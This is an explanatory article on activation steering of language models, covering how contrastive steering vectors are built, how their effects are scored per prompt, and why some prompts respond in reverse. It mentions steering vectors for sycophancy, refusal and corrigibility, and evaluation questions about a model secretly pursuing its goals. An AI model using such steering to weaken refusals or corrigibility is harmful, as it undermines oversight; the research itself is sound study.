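# Why Activation Steering Works on Some Prompts and Fails on Others

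## How activation steering works and how its effect is scored

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. It works by adding a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the numbers the model computes between prompt and answer. If the vector suits the behaviour, adding it makes the text show more of that behaviour, and subtracting it makes the text show less. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, in which a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. The model calls this a great idea when a vector for sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) is added, and declines to recommend the diet when the vector is subtracted.

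The same steering vector at the same strength helps on some prompts, does nothing on others, and pushes behaviour in the wrong direction on still others. Describing this variation precisely requires knowing what the user adds to the model's activations, where they add it, and which number measures the effect.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from a token's current vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream, and most steering work has adopted the paper's terms. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers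 have added. The attention part of each layer also moves information from one token's stream to another's, so the vectors at the end of a question can depend on its beginning.

A token's activation at a given layer is the value of its residual stream there. Llama 2 7B Chat has 32 layers, and each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more probable as the next one. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

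Steering relies on each layer adding its output to a running sum, called the residual stream. If a user adds a vector at layer 13, layer 14 receives it as one more term in that sum, just as if an earlier layer had added it. The vector stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

### Contrastive activation addition, step by step

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to the model's activations while it continued some other text. This required only two short prompts, whereas earlier work, such as that of Subramani and colleagues (2022), required a new optimisation run for every vector. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, described a wider programme of reading and controlling a model's internal representations,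 with applications including honesty and power-seeking. Panickssery and colleagues (2023) then replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds of pairs to average out noise, and named the result contrastive activation addition (CAA). Their paper is also cited as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), because the conference version lists the same first author under a different surname.

CAA starts from questions with two answer options, one of which shows the behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example from a dataset on short-sightedness about rewards. The prompt offers a choice between (A) 100 dollars after a week and (B) 10 dollars now. The user makes two copies of the question, ending the positive example with "(B" and the negative example with "(A", so the two texts differ only in their last token.

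The model then processes both texts without generating any text of its own, and the user records the residual stream at the answer letter's position in one chosen layer. Subtracting the negative activation from the positive one gives a difference vector. Whatever the two copies have in common, such as topic and wording, should largely cancel.

A single difference still carries a good deal that belongs to that one question, including the plain fact that the letter was B and not A. So the user repeats the procedure over N questions and takes the mean:

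v = (1/N) Σ [ a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) ]

Here a(x, y) is the activation at the chosen layer for question x followed by answer y, where y⁺ shows the behaviour and y⁻ does not. The effect of the answer letter cancels only if the positive answer is A about as often as it is B, so Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomise the letters in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. The vector v also equals the mean of the positive activations minus the mean of the negative ones, so the pairing of examples does not affect it.

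To steer, the user runs the model on a new prompt and, at the chosen layer, replaces the activation h with

h' = h + αv

The strength is α. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour, a negative α pushes it away, and α = 0 leaves it unchanged. The later layers run as usual on the altered sum.

The added vector αv is the same for every prompt, whether the question is about dessert or tax law. So any difference in its effect between two prompts that isn't due to chance in sampling the text must come from h or from what the later layers compute after αv is added.

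### What the user has to choose

The formula leaves four things open, and papers that all describe their method as steering settle them differently.

The first step is to collect source examples. Panickssery and colleagues used between 290 and 1,000 questions per behaviour, and Braun used 250 after checking how quickly the vector stabilises as examples are added. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 50 texts that show a concept and 50 that do not, without a multiple-choice format. The examples determine what v can represent, because anything that differs systematically between the positive and negative sets ends up in the mean difference, whether or not the user intended it.

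Users normally choose the layer by steering at each one in turn on held-out questions and keeping the one with the largest effect. For Llama 2 7B Chat, this was layer 13 or a neighbouring layer, and for the 13-billion-parameter version it was usually layer 14 or 15. Tan and colleagues also chose layer 13 for the smaller Llama model, and layer 21 for Alibaba's Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

Steering methods differ in the token positions where they add the vector. Turner and colleagues added theirs near the start of the prompt, Panickssery and colleagues at every position after the user's prompt, and Tan and colleagues only at the last token. The last two methods are nearly equivalent for a multiple-choice question, where only the next token counts. They differ for an answer of several paragraphs, because adding the vector at every new token means adding it hundreds of times. Panickssery and colleagues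 suspect that this limits how strongly one can steer before the text gets worse, and that steering at fewer positions might work better.

The strength of steering depends on both α and the length of v, because the model receives αv. Panickssery and colleagues rescale their vectors to a common length across behaviours. Tan and colleagues keep the natural length of the mean difference, arguing that α = 1 then has a comparable meaning across concepts and layers. Fan and colleagues compared mean-difference vectors with vectors from a trained linear classifier and found that, on two of their three models, the classifier vectors needed an α roughly twenty times larger for a similar effect. Values of α are therefore not directly comparable between papers. Within a single set-up, too small an α leaves the behaviour unchanged, and too large an α makes the text incoherent, which is called over-steering.

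### Scoring with two answer options

The cheapest test reuses the format of the training questions. The user gives the model a new question with options (A) and (B) and ends the prompt with an open bracket, so that the next token should be one of the two letters. The score is the difference between their logits:

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

Tan and colleagues call this the model's propensity for the behaviour. It is positive when the model favours the answer that shows the behaviour. They found that A and B consistently had the two highest logits at this point, which justifies ignoring the rest of the vocabulary.

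Panickssery and colleagues report the probability of the positive answer instead. With only two options, this is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so the two scores always move in the same direction, but the sizes of their changes can differ a lot. A rise in m from 0 to 1 lifts p from 0.50 to 0.73, while a rise from 4 to 5 lifts it only from 0.98 to 0.99. On a prompt where the model already strongly favors one answer, steering can seem to have no effect on the probability even when it moves the logits as much as it does on other prompts.

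To measure steering's effect, Tan and colleagues compute m at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and call the result the propensity curve. They then fit a straight line to the curve by least squares. The slope of that line, called the steerability, is how much the logit difference rises per unit of α. One can compute steerability for a single prompt, or for a dataset by first averaging m over the prompts at each strength.

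For example, if the strengths α are −1, 0 and 1, the least-squares slope is (m(1) − m(−1)) / 2, where m(α) is the value of m at strength α.

| | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt P | −2.6 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Prompt Q | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Mean of P and Q | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

On prompt P, steering at α = 1 has the intended effect of switching the model's favoured answer to the one that shows the behaviour. Prompt Q is anti-steerable, meaning that its slope is negative and adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely. The printed letters alone don't show this, because m stays above zero on Q throughout and the favoured answer never changes.

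The bottom row has a slope of 0.6, the average of 1.8 and −0.6. The least-squares slope is linear in the scores, so a dataset's steerability always equals the mean steerability of its prompts. A dataset can therefore have a clearly positive steerability even when many of its prompts have negative steerability.

The slope also ignores the unsteered score when the strengths are placed evenly around zero. For example, if m is 1 at α = −1, 0 at α = 0 and 1 at α = 1, steering in either direction raises m by 1, but the steerability is exactly zero.

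### Scoring open-ended text

People mostly use language models to write text rather than to answer multiple-choice questions. Tan and colleagues agree that open-ended text is the setting of ultimate interest, but they chose multiple choice because free text is hard to score objectively. They defend this choice by citing earlier findings that results from the two formats generally correlate, and that a model that begins its answer with a letter usually goes on to justify it.

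The correlation is loose enough that the choice of scoring method matters. Panickssery and colleagues scored Llama 2 7B Chat, steered at layer 13, in both ways. The multiple-choice scores are mean probabilities of the answer that shows the behaviour. The open-ended scores are means of GPT-4's ratings, from 0 to 10, of how much each written answer shows the behaviour. Each cell below gives the scores at α = −1, 0 and 1.

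| Behaviour | Multiple choice | Open-ended text |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.91 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Myopic reward (preferring less, sooner) | 0.40 / 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 / 0.74 / 0.89 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

For corrigibility, the multiple-choice and open-ended scores agree. For refusal, steering greatly shifts which letter the model chooses but has no effect on its written answers. For sycophancy, adding the vector slightly lowers the multiple-choice score and doubles the open-ended one. Different test questions may explain part of the sycophancy gap, since Panickssery and colleagues wrote the open-ended ones by hand. They can't explain the refusal gap, because the open-ended refusal questions were held-out multiple-choice questions with the options removed.

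A second language model that rates the text in this way is called a judge. One rating for the behaviour is not enough, because a steered model can score well on it with nonsense on the right topic. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, therefore has its judge rate, from 0 to 2, whether the concept is present, whether the text follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. A single combined question had worked badly because the judge tended to overlook a missing concept when the answer followed the instruction. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) gives the wording for the concept rating, which instructs the judge to ignore grammar and logical coherence. It obtains each rating in a separate call so that none can influence another.

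The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which *Steering LLMs?* (2026) writes as

score = 3 / (1/instruction + 1/concept + 1/fluency)

A single low rating reduces the harmonic mean more than it would an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. As any one rating approaches 0, so does the score, however high the other two are, whereas the ordinary average of 2, 2 and 0 is 1.33.

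Fan and colleagues have their judge assign one of three labels instead of a score on a scale. For the question "What is machine learning?" and the concept "response contains emojis", a plain definition counts as under-steered, a definition with one or two emojis as successful, and an unbroken run of emojis as over-steered. To avoid crediting steering for what the model does anyway, they leave out every combination of prompt and concept that the judge labels successful without steering, such as a formal tone in the summary of an academic paper.

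The labels record whether the model can still write a coherent sentence, which the difference between two logits cannot measure. But they don't distinguish answers in which the vector had no effect from answers in which it pushed the wrong way. Both lack the concept, so both count as under-steered, and a study that relies on these labels cannot report how many prompts are anti-steerable.

A judge's labels are more reliable than its finer ratings. Fan and colleagues had three people annotate 600 steered answers, and the annotations agreed with the judge's labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), the check behind *AxBench* had five people rate 30 steered texts each. The judge's finer ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, and people's ratings correlated with each other's at 0.57. The judge is about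 as good as a human rater, but human raters differ a good deal over the same text. Although much of that noise averages out over thousands of answers, a single rating of one answer is weak evidence of whether steering worked on a particular prompt.

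## The effect on one prompt and the average effect

To tell whether steering helped on a prompt, we have to compare the model's answers with and without the steering vector. Statisticians write the scores of these two answers as Y(1) and Y(0), where 1 means steering is on and 0 means it is off. Y(1) does not mean α = 1. The score Y can be a logit difference, a judge's rating, or 1 if the behaviour appears and 0 if it doesn't.

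The individual effect of steering on a prompt is Y(1) − Y(0). On prompt P in the worked example above, steering at α = 1 raised the logit difference from −1.0 to 1.0, an effect of +2.0. On prompt Q, it lowered the logit difference from 2.0 to 1.2, an effect of −0.8. These effects differ from the steerabilities of 1.8 and −0.6, which are calculated without the unsteered run.

Y(1), the outcome under treatment, is well defined only when the treatment is fully specified. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (Hoogland, IntHout and colleagues, 2021) explains that if patients take different doses for different lengths of time and the trial labels them all "treated", the difference between treated and untreated is no longer clearly defined. *Compared to What?* (2026) makes the same point about experiments that change one fact in a prompt, such as a patient's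 gender, since many different wordings can express that change. In steering, the treatment is the vector together with the layer, the token positions and the strength. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a steering vector had almost no effect when scaled to the size of the natural change in the model's activations but changed the answer at its much larger conventional size, so the two strengths count as separate treatments.

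### Running the same prompt both ways

In medicine, nobody can observe a treatment's effect on an individual patient, because a treated patient has no untreated outcome to compare with. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. He allowed that some cases look easier, such as flicking a light switch, which seems to show what the room is like with the switch on and off. But that inference assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on when the switch is tried and that the earlier trial doesn't affect the later one.

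A language model meets both assumptions far better than a patient does. Its weights stay the same while it answers, and the user can start each run from the same prompt with nothing else in the context. The user can therefore record Y(0) without the vector and Y(1) with it. The logit difference has no randomness because it comes from a single pass through the model. For written answers, the user can choose greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit. The user can then observe the individual effect, apart from any error in the judge's score.

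Greedy decoding does not always give the same output for the same prompt, though. Hardware usually processes prompts in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 next-token choices from a small Qwen model run on one prompt at a time and in batches of 32. Repeating the single-prompt run changed no choices, but batching changed 62 (0.19%), all where the top two logits were within 0.05 of each other. One changed token can alter everything after it, and on maths problems 53.8% of whole answers differed between the two batch sizes for the model without the paper's corrective training. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a single prompt on which Qwen3-8B's answer diverged at token 58 in a batch of eight but matched the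 original in the other batches tried.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of hardware and batch size and found that using 32-bit numbers nearly removes the problem. A precaution that takes less compute is to keep the hardware and batch size the same for the steered and unsteered runs. Rerunning the unsteered prompt in a different batch also helps, because steering can't have caused any change in its score.

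We can observe steering's effect on a prompt only after running it, but anyone who relies on steering to control a model needs to know its effect on prompts users haven't written yet. One could run every new prompt with and without steering and keep the better answer, but this doubles the computation needed for generation and requires a judge good enough to choose between the answers. Otherwise, one has to predict the effect from what one knows about the prompt before running it.

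### What an average can hide

The average effect over a set of prompts is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Clinical trials can work because of the right-hand side. Researchers treat one randomly chosen group, leave another untreated and subtract one mean from the other, without seeing both outcomes for anyone. The right-hand side is also why the result can hide harm. In the following invented example, Y is 1 when the behaviour appears, and the table gives the rate at which it appears.

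| Prompts | Share of prompts | Rate without steering | Rate with steering | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 60% | 0.20 | 0.80 | +0.60 |
| Instructions | 40% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| All | 100% | 0.36 | 0.56 | +0.20 |

The average effect is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.20. A reader given only this number would think the vector works modestly well, although it makes the behaviour less likely on two prompts in five.

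The two overall rates don't show how much harm steering does. Suppose every prompt gives a fixed answer, so that each Y is always 0 or always 1. Rates of 0.36 and 0.56 could then mean that steering added the behaviour on 20% of prompts and removed it on none. They could also mean that it added the behaviour on 56% and removed it on 36%. In a medical trial with one outcome per patient, researchers cannot tell these cases apart. With a model, the user can run each prompt with and without steering and count how often steering adds or removes the behaviour.

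A conditional effect is the average effect among prompts that share some features x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

In the table, the feature is the kind of prompt, and the conditional effects are +0.60 and −0.40. Averaging them over the population gives the average effect. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) note this in a study of students' course choices, *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*. Hoogland and colleagues point out that the "individualised" effects of personalised medicine are also conditional effects, because they apply to groups of patients with the same recorded characteristics.

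The features must be fixed before steering begins, such as the length of the prompt or the model's unsteered score. The length of the steered answer can't be used, because steering may have changed it. When Fan and colleagues leave out every pair of prompt and concept that succeeds without steering, they also measure a conditional effect. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the remaining pairs all have Y(0) = 0, so no individual effect among them can be negative.

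A conditional effect can hide as much variation as an overall one. If English and French prompts contain the same mixture of questions and instructions, the conditional effect is +0.20 in both languages. Language then doesn't help predict the effect, even though the effect varies a great deal between prompts. In *Evaluating and Testing for Actionable Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, Ashouri and Henderson (2025) similarly note that, in clinical data, real variation in the effect may be too small, or too hard to learn from the available sample, to improve a model's predictions of outcomes. This holds whether one compares two subgroups or fits a causal forest (an ensemble of decision trees built to estimate effects).

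Statisticians also distinguish effects that differ in size from effects that differ in sign, and call the second kind qualitative interactions. If steering helps some prompts by 0.2 and others by 0.6, one might still steer them all. In the table, it makes sense to steer only the questions and not the instructions, which raises the overall rate from 0.36 to 0.72. Steering everything raises it to 0.56.

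### Noise that looks like variation between prompts

Most deployed models sample their answers at random, so a model can show the behaviour on one run of a prompt and not on the next. The effect of steering on that prompt is the difference between the success rates with and without steering, and the user has to estimate both from a limited number of answers.

Suppose that on every prompt the success rate is 0.2 without steering and 0.6 with it. The true effect is +0.4 everywhere, with no variation at all. If the user samples five answers per prompt in each condition, the measured effect has a standard deviation of

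√(0.2 × 0.8 / 5 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 5) = √0.08 ≈ 0.28

About 14% of the prompts will show an effect of +0.8 or more, about 10% will show none, and 4% will show a negative effect. A researcher who sorted the prompts by measured effect would find some that look highly steerable and others that look anti-steerable, but all of these differences would be due to chance.

Psychiatry has had the same problem. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* uses a simulated trial of 30 patients to show how easily one can look only at the treated group and divide it by outcome into "responders" and "non-responders". Outcomes in the placebo group also vary, and they overlap with those in the treated group. The equivalent mistake in steering is to read only the steered answers and credit the vector with every one that shows the behaviour.

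Repeated samples make it possible to separate noise from true variation. With k answers per prompt in each condition,

variance of measured effects = variance of true effects + noise variance / k

Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, derive this for trials that switch each patient back and forth between two treatments. They write it as ψ² + 2σ²/k, where ψ² is the variance of the true effects and σ² is the variance of a single measurement. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the same decomposition for the difference between two language models on the same questions. It applies directly when one model is the steered version of the other.

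For a yes-or-no outcome, if a fraction p̂ of the k answers in one condition show the behaviour, the user estimates the noise variance of that fraction as p̂(1 − p̂)/(k − 1). The user adds the estimates for the two conditions, averages the sums over prompts, and subtracts the result from the variance of the measured effects. When every prompt has the same rates, the noise variance is 0.08 and, apart from estimation error, accounts for all the variance in the measured effects. With the questions and instructions in the table, the measured effects would have a variance of about 0.31, of which 0.07 is noise and 0.24 is real variation between prompts. With a single answer per condition, k − 1 is zero, so the user cannot separate noise from real variation.

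Doctors can rarely measure a drug's effect on an individual patient. *Response heterogeneity* explains that a trial would have to give each patient both the drug and the placebo more than once, which usually takes too long, costs too much or is unethical. Repeating the measurement on a language model only takes more computing. Twenty answers per condition reduce the standard deviation of the noise from 0.28 to 0.14, and a hundred reduce it to 0.06.

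The variances also improve the estimate for a single prompt. Araujo and colleagues take a weighted average of the patient's own measured effect and the average effect over all patients, with more weight on the patient's own result when true variation is large or the measurements are many. Suppose that the average effect of steering is +0.4 and that true variation and noise each have a variance of 0.08. The two then get equal weight, so a prompt with a measured effect of −0.2 has a best estimate of +0.1. The prompt looked anti-steerable, but on this evidence steering more likely helps it a little. (Araujo and colleagues work with continuous, normally distributed outcomes, so for success rates the formula is an approximation.)

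Running both conditions on the same prompts greatly reduces the data needed to estimate the average effect alone. Wang gives figures for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two models' scores must differ by about 11 percentage points to tell the models apart. Pairing the answers by problem and averaging over repeated samples lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

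Greedy decoding removes the sampling noise, but it can exaggerate how much prompts differ. On a question with two answer options, the greedy answer changes only when the probability crosses 0.5. If steering moves the probability from 0.45 to 0.55, the answer flips and the measured effect is 1. If steering moves it from 0.05 to 0.45, the answer stays the same and the measured effect is 0, although the probability moved four times as far. Wang found a similar pattern on a benchmark of code questions. Most of the variance came from differences between repeated answers to the same question at a high sampling temperature (more randomness in the choice of tokens) and from differences between questions at a low one, while the total stayed about the same. Greedy runs are therefore the right measure for a system that will decode greedily, but they may mislead about one that will sample.

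One can also pair individual sampled answers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) treats the randomness in sampling as an input separate from the model. By keeping the random draws fixed and changing only the model, one can see what a particular text would have been after the change. For steering, this gives a paired Y(1) and Y(0) for every draw. Their difference still varies from draw to draw, so estimating the prompt's success rates still takes many draws.

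### The scale of the score

Even without noise, whether the effect varies across prompts can depend on the units used to measure it. The table shows the effect of a vector that adds exactly 2 to the logit difference on every prompt, using the earlier conversion from logits to probabilities.

| Probability before | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.13 | +0.11 |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | +0.46 |
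| 0.50 | 0.88 | +0.38 |
| 0.98 | 0.997 | +0.017 |

The effect is constant in logits, but in probabilities it is 27 times larger on the second prompt than on the last. Clinical researchers are familiar with this, and Hoogland and colleagues recommend modelling treatment on the logit scale partly because a constant effect on that scale can produce the different changes in risk that doctors see between patients.

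There is evidence that steering often shifts the log odds of a concept (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of its absence) by roughly the same amount whatever the input. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) models steering as a constant shift of this kind, to which examples in the prompt add their own shift. The paper tests this on Llama-3.1-8B with yes-or-no questions about five personas, such as a psychopathic one. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the language model's actual ones. The predictions depend on the steering strength and the number of examples in the prompt, so the result is good evidence about how the probabilities change with those two quantities, but weaker evidence that every question shifts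 by the same amount.

If the shift were constant, differences in starting point alone would explain many of the prompts on which steering seems to do nothing. They could not explain anti-steerable prompts, because a constant shift has the same sign on every prompt, and the effect on a single prompt has the same sign on both scales.

Steering that raises the logit difference on a single prompt also raises the probability, but the average effect over several prompts can be positive in logits and negative in probability. Suppose that steering lowers one prompt's logit difference from 0 to −1 and raises another's from 4 to 6. The mean change in logits is +0.5. But the first probability falls from 0.50 to 0.27 while the second rises only from 0.982 to 0.998, so the mean change in probability is −0.11. Two studies of the same vector on the same prompts could therefore reach opposite conclusions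 about whether it works, without either making an error, if one averages logits and the other averages probabilities.

Whether a variable modifies an effect also depends on the scale. In an example from *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, treatment raises the outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. The differences are equal, but the ratios are 2 and 1.33, so group membership modifies the effect on the ratio scale but not on the difference scale. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if the treatment and the other variable both influence the outcome, the effect must vary on at least one of these two scales. Saying that steering's effect "depends on the prompt" is therefore not very informative unless researchers also say which score they used.

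### Concepts, prompts, models and samples

Steering may be called unreliable because its results vary between concepts, between prompts for one concept, between models, or between repeated answers to one prompt. These problems call for different remedies. If a vector fails on nearly every prompt, users need another vector or another method, but if it fails on only some, they need a way to recognise those prompts.

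Steering works much better for some concepts than for others. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average score of 90.8 for steering towards personality traits and 51.4 for steering towards the manner of public figures. Prompting Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.9 and 89.1 respectively, so a model of that size can imitate public figures. Fan and colleagues found a similar spread with mean-difference vectors on Qwen3-1.7B, where steering succeeded in 10% of attempts for formatting concepts such as emojis or capitals, and in 24% for discourse features such as asking a clarifying question. These rates are low partly because they include every steering strength tried, even the unsuitable ones.

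Fan and colleagues also conclude that prompts matter less than concepts. However, their curve for each prompt pools the results for all the concepts, so a prompt on which one vector works well and another works badly can look average. Their result shows that few prompts are easy or hard to steer in general, but it doesn't show how much prompts differ for a given concept.

Success rates also differ between models, and which model does better depends on the steering method. In the same experiments, mean-difference vectors succeeded more often on Qwen3-1.7B (19%) than on LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct (16%), while vectors from a trained classifier succeeded more often on the Llama model (18%) than on Qwen (11%).

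The clearest figures on repeated samples come from ordinary prompting. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 versions of the prompt and 100 answers to each.

| Source of variance | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
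| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Repeated answers to one prompt | 11% | 34% |

Most of the remainder came from particular combinations of model and prompt. A researcher with one answer per prompt would have seen plenty of variation in the number of ideas and could easily have attributed it to the prompts. However, these shares describe variation in the outcome, and steering research needs variation in the effect. Prompts can differ widely in Y(0) even if steering adds the same amount to each. Araujo and colleagues make the same distinction between patients who differ in their health and patients who differ in their response to treatment.

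"Prompt" can mean a request or one particular wording of it. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates the difficulty of a question from its wording, and both from variation between runs. A vector that works on one phrasing of a request but fails on a paraphrase has a different problem from one that fails on a whole topic.

More data reduces only the error from the factors it samples. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows that averaging over more questions, wordings and repeated runs shrinks the error from each of them, but the error from the choice of model and temperature remains until one tests other models and temperatures. Testing one vector on a thousand more prompts would therefore give a more precise average effect for that vector on that model, but would not show how the corresponding vector behaves on another model.

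## Prompts on which steering does nothing or the opposite

Early steering papers reported average effects over a test set. Tan and colleagues were the first to calculate steerability for each prompt. In all 40 of their datasets, the vector had the intended effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others.

Most of these datasets come from the Model-Written Evaluations, for which a language model wrote 1,000 questions on each of more than 100 behaviours. Tan and colleagues sampled from the persona questions, which cover topics including political views, religions and personality traits. They added the questions on AI risk, sycophancy and truthfulness that Panickssery and colleagues had used. A typical question is whether the model would say that it can pursue its goals better by working in secret, with Yes and No as options (A) and (B).

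They built each vector from 40% of a dataset's questions, used 10% to choose settings and tested on the other 50%. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, each at a single layer, and calculated the steerability of every test question from its scores at seven strengths. These were favourable conditions, because the training and test questions shared a topic, a format and a set of instructions. (On average, the vectors did somewhat worse when the instructions changed.)

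Slopes varied widely within each dataset, and their distribution depended on how well the vector worked overall. Where the median slope was high, as on questions about accepting neutral changes to one's goals, the slopes tended to form a single hump around it. Where the median was low, as on questions testing short-sightedness about rewards, they more often formed two clusters, one on each side of the median. In some datasets one cluster lay below zero, and in several almost half the prompts were anti-steerable. The mean slope for such a dataset makes the vector look weak, though it may have had a strong effect on most prompts, in one direction on some and the opposite direction on others.

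The pattern appears in more than one model. The datasets rank in much the same order by steerability on Llama as on Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean identical orders). Ranking them by how much steerability varies between prompts gives a correlation of 0.47. Tan and colleagues conclude that the variation comes partly from the datasets, although the two models differ a good deal in which datasets vary most.

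### The label on the wanted answer

Some of this variation comes from the format of the answer rather than the subject of the question. Tan and colleagues grouped the prompts by whether the answer that shows the behaviour was option A or B and, for the persona questions, whether it was Yes or No. Mean steerability differed greatly between the groups, which they call steerability bias. The vector for accepting neutral goal changes worked better when the answer showing the behaviour was B, while a vector for a model's awareness of being a language model worked better when it was A. Across datasets, neither letter had a consistent advantage, but steering towards Yes was generally easier than steering towards No.

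A made-up example shows how such a bias can produce two clusters. Suppose each unit of α raises the logit of the wanted answer relative to the other answer by 0.3 on every prompt. Suppose it also raises the logit of A relative to B by 0.8, and the logit of Yes relative to No by 0.2, whatever the question.

| Answer that shows the behaviour | Steerability |
|---|---|
| (A) Yes | 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.3 |
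| (A) No | 0.3 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.9 |
| (B) Yes | 0.3 − 0.8 + 0.2 = −0.3 |
| (B) No | 0.3 − 0.8 − 0.2 = −0.7 |

If the four kinds of prompt are equally common, the mean is 0.3 and half the prompts are anti-steerable, even though the vector promotes the behaviour itself by the same amount on every prompt.

Tan and colleagues had already applied the obvious remedy, which is to balance the labels in the training questions. Balancing can keep a constant difference between the letters out of the mean, but it does not control how later layers turn the resulting vector into logits for particular letters on a new prompt.

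Recalibrating the model's answers doesn't help either. If a model favours A on every question, calibration corrects this by subtracting a constant from A's logit. Because the constant is the same at every steering strength, it moves the whole propensity curve up or down without changing its slope.

A researcher could ask each test question twice, swapping the options the second time, and average the two slopes. In the example above, this would cancel the 0.8 that comes from the letter. Averaging would give a better estimate of how the vector affects the behaviour, but it wouldn't help a user whose model answers only one version of the question.

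In some datasets, the answer's letter and the choice between Yes and No account for much of the variance in steerability, but in others most of the variance remains after Tan and colleagues remove the effects of both. They suspect that models have other, unidentified steerability biases. The remaining variance could also include real differences in how prompts on the same topic respond to the vector, and comparing answer labels can't separate these differences from unidentified biases.

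### Telling a reversal from the alternatives

Some negative slopes are so small that the vector has practically no effect, rather than the opposite of the intended one. A slope near zero can also come from a ceiling effect, where the model already shows the behaviour so strongly that the score cannot rise further.

Noise explains little of the multiple-choice evidence, because the logit difference involves no random sampling. Small rounding differences between runs could flip the sign of a slope near zero, but they could not produce a cluster of prompts with slopes well below zero.

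It is hard to distinguish a vector that reverses behaviour from one that has no consistent effect. A useless vector still raises the logits slightly on some prompts and lowers them on others, so about half its slopes are negative. An anti-steerable share (the share of prompts with negative slopes) near 50% could therefore come from a vector that does almost nothing or from one that works strongly in both directions. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, this share depends only on the ratio of their mean to their standard deviation. It is 3% when the ratio is 1.9, one third when the ratio is 0.43, and 50% when the ratio is zero.

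Separating these cases requires looking at the size of the effects as well as their sign. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) count steering as effective only if it moves the logit difference by at least 0.2 in the intended direction. For a model undecided between two answers, that changes the probability by about five percentage points. They admit that nobody has established how large a shift must be to matter, but even a rough threshold keeps tiny negative changes from counting as reversals.

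Tan and colleagues also found that many whole behaviours barely responded to steering. To check whether poor settings were to blame, they repeated the search for the best layer on the datasets where steering worked worst, and the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. Changing the range of steering strengths made little difference to the overall pattern. They suggest that the datasets may be too small or of poor quality, that the model may not represent the behaviour along a single direction, or that the model may treat what people call one behaviour as several.

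Ceiling effects explain none of the anti-steerable prompts that Tan and colleagues found, and probably few of the prompts on which steering had no effect. A ceiling can reduce an effect to zero, but it can't make steering lower a prompt's score. Ceilings also matter less for logit differences, which have no upper limit, than for probabilities. And because Tan and colleagues steered in both directions, a prompt on which the model already strongly shows the behaviour could still have a positive slope if steering with negative strengths reduced it.

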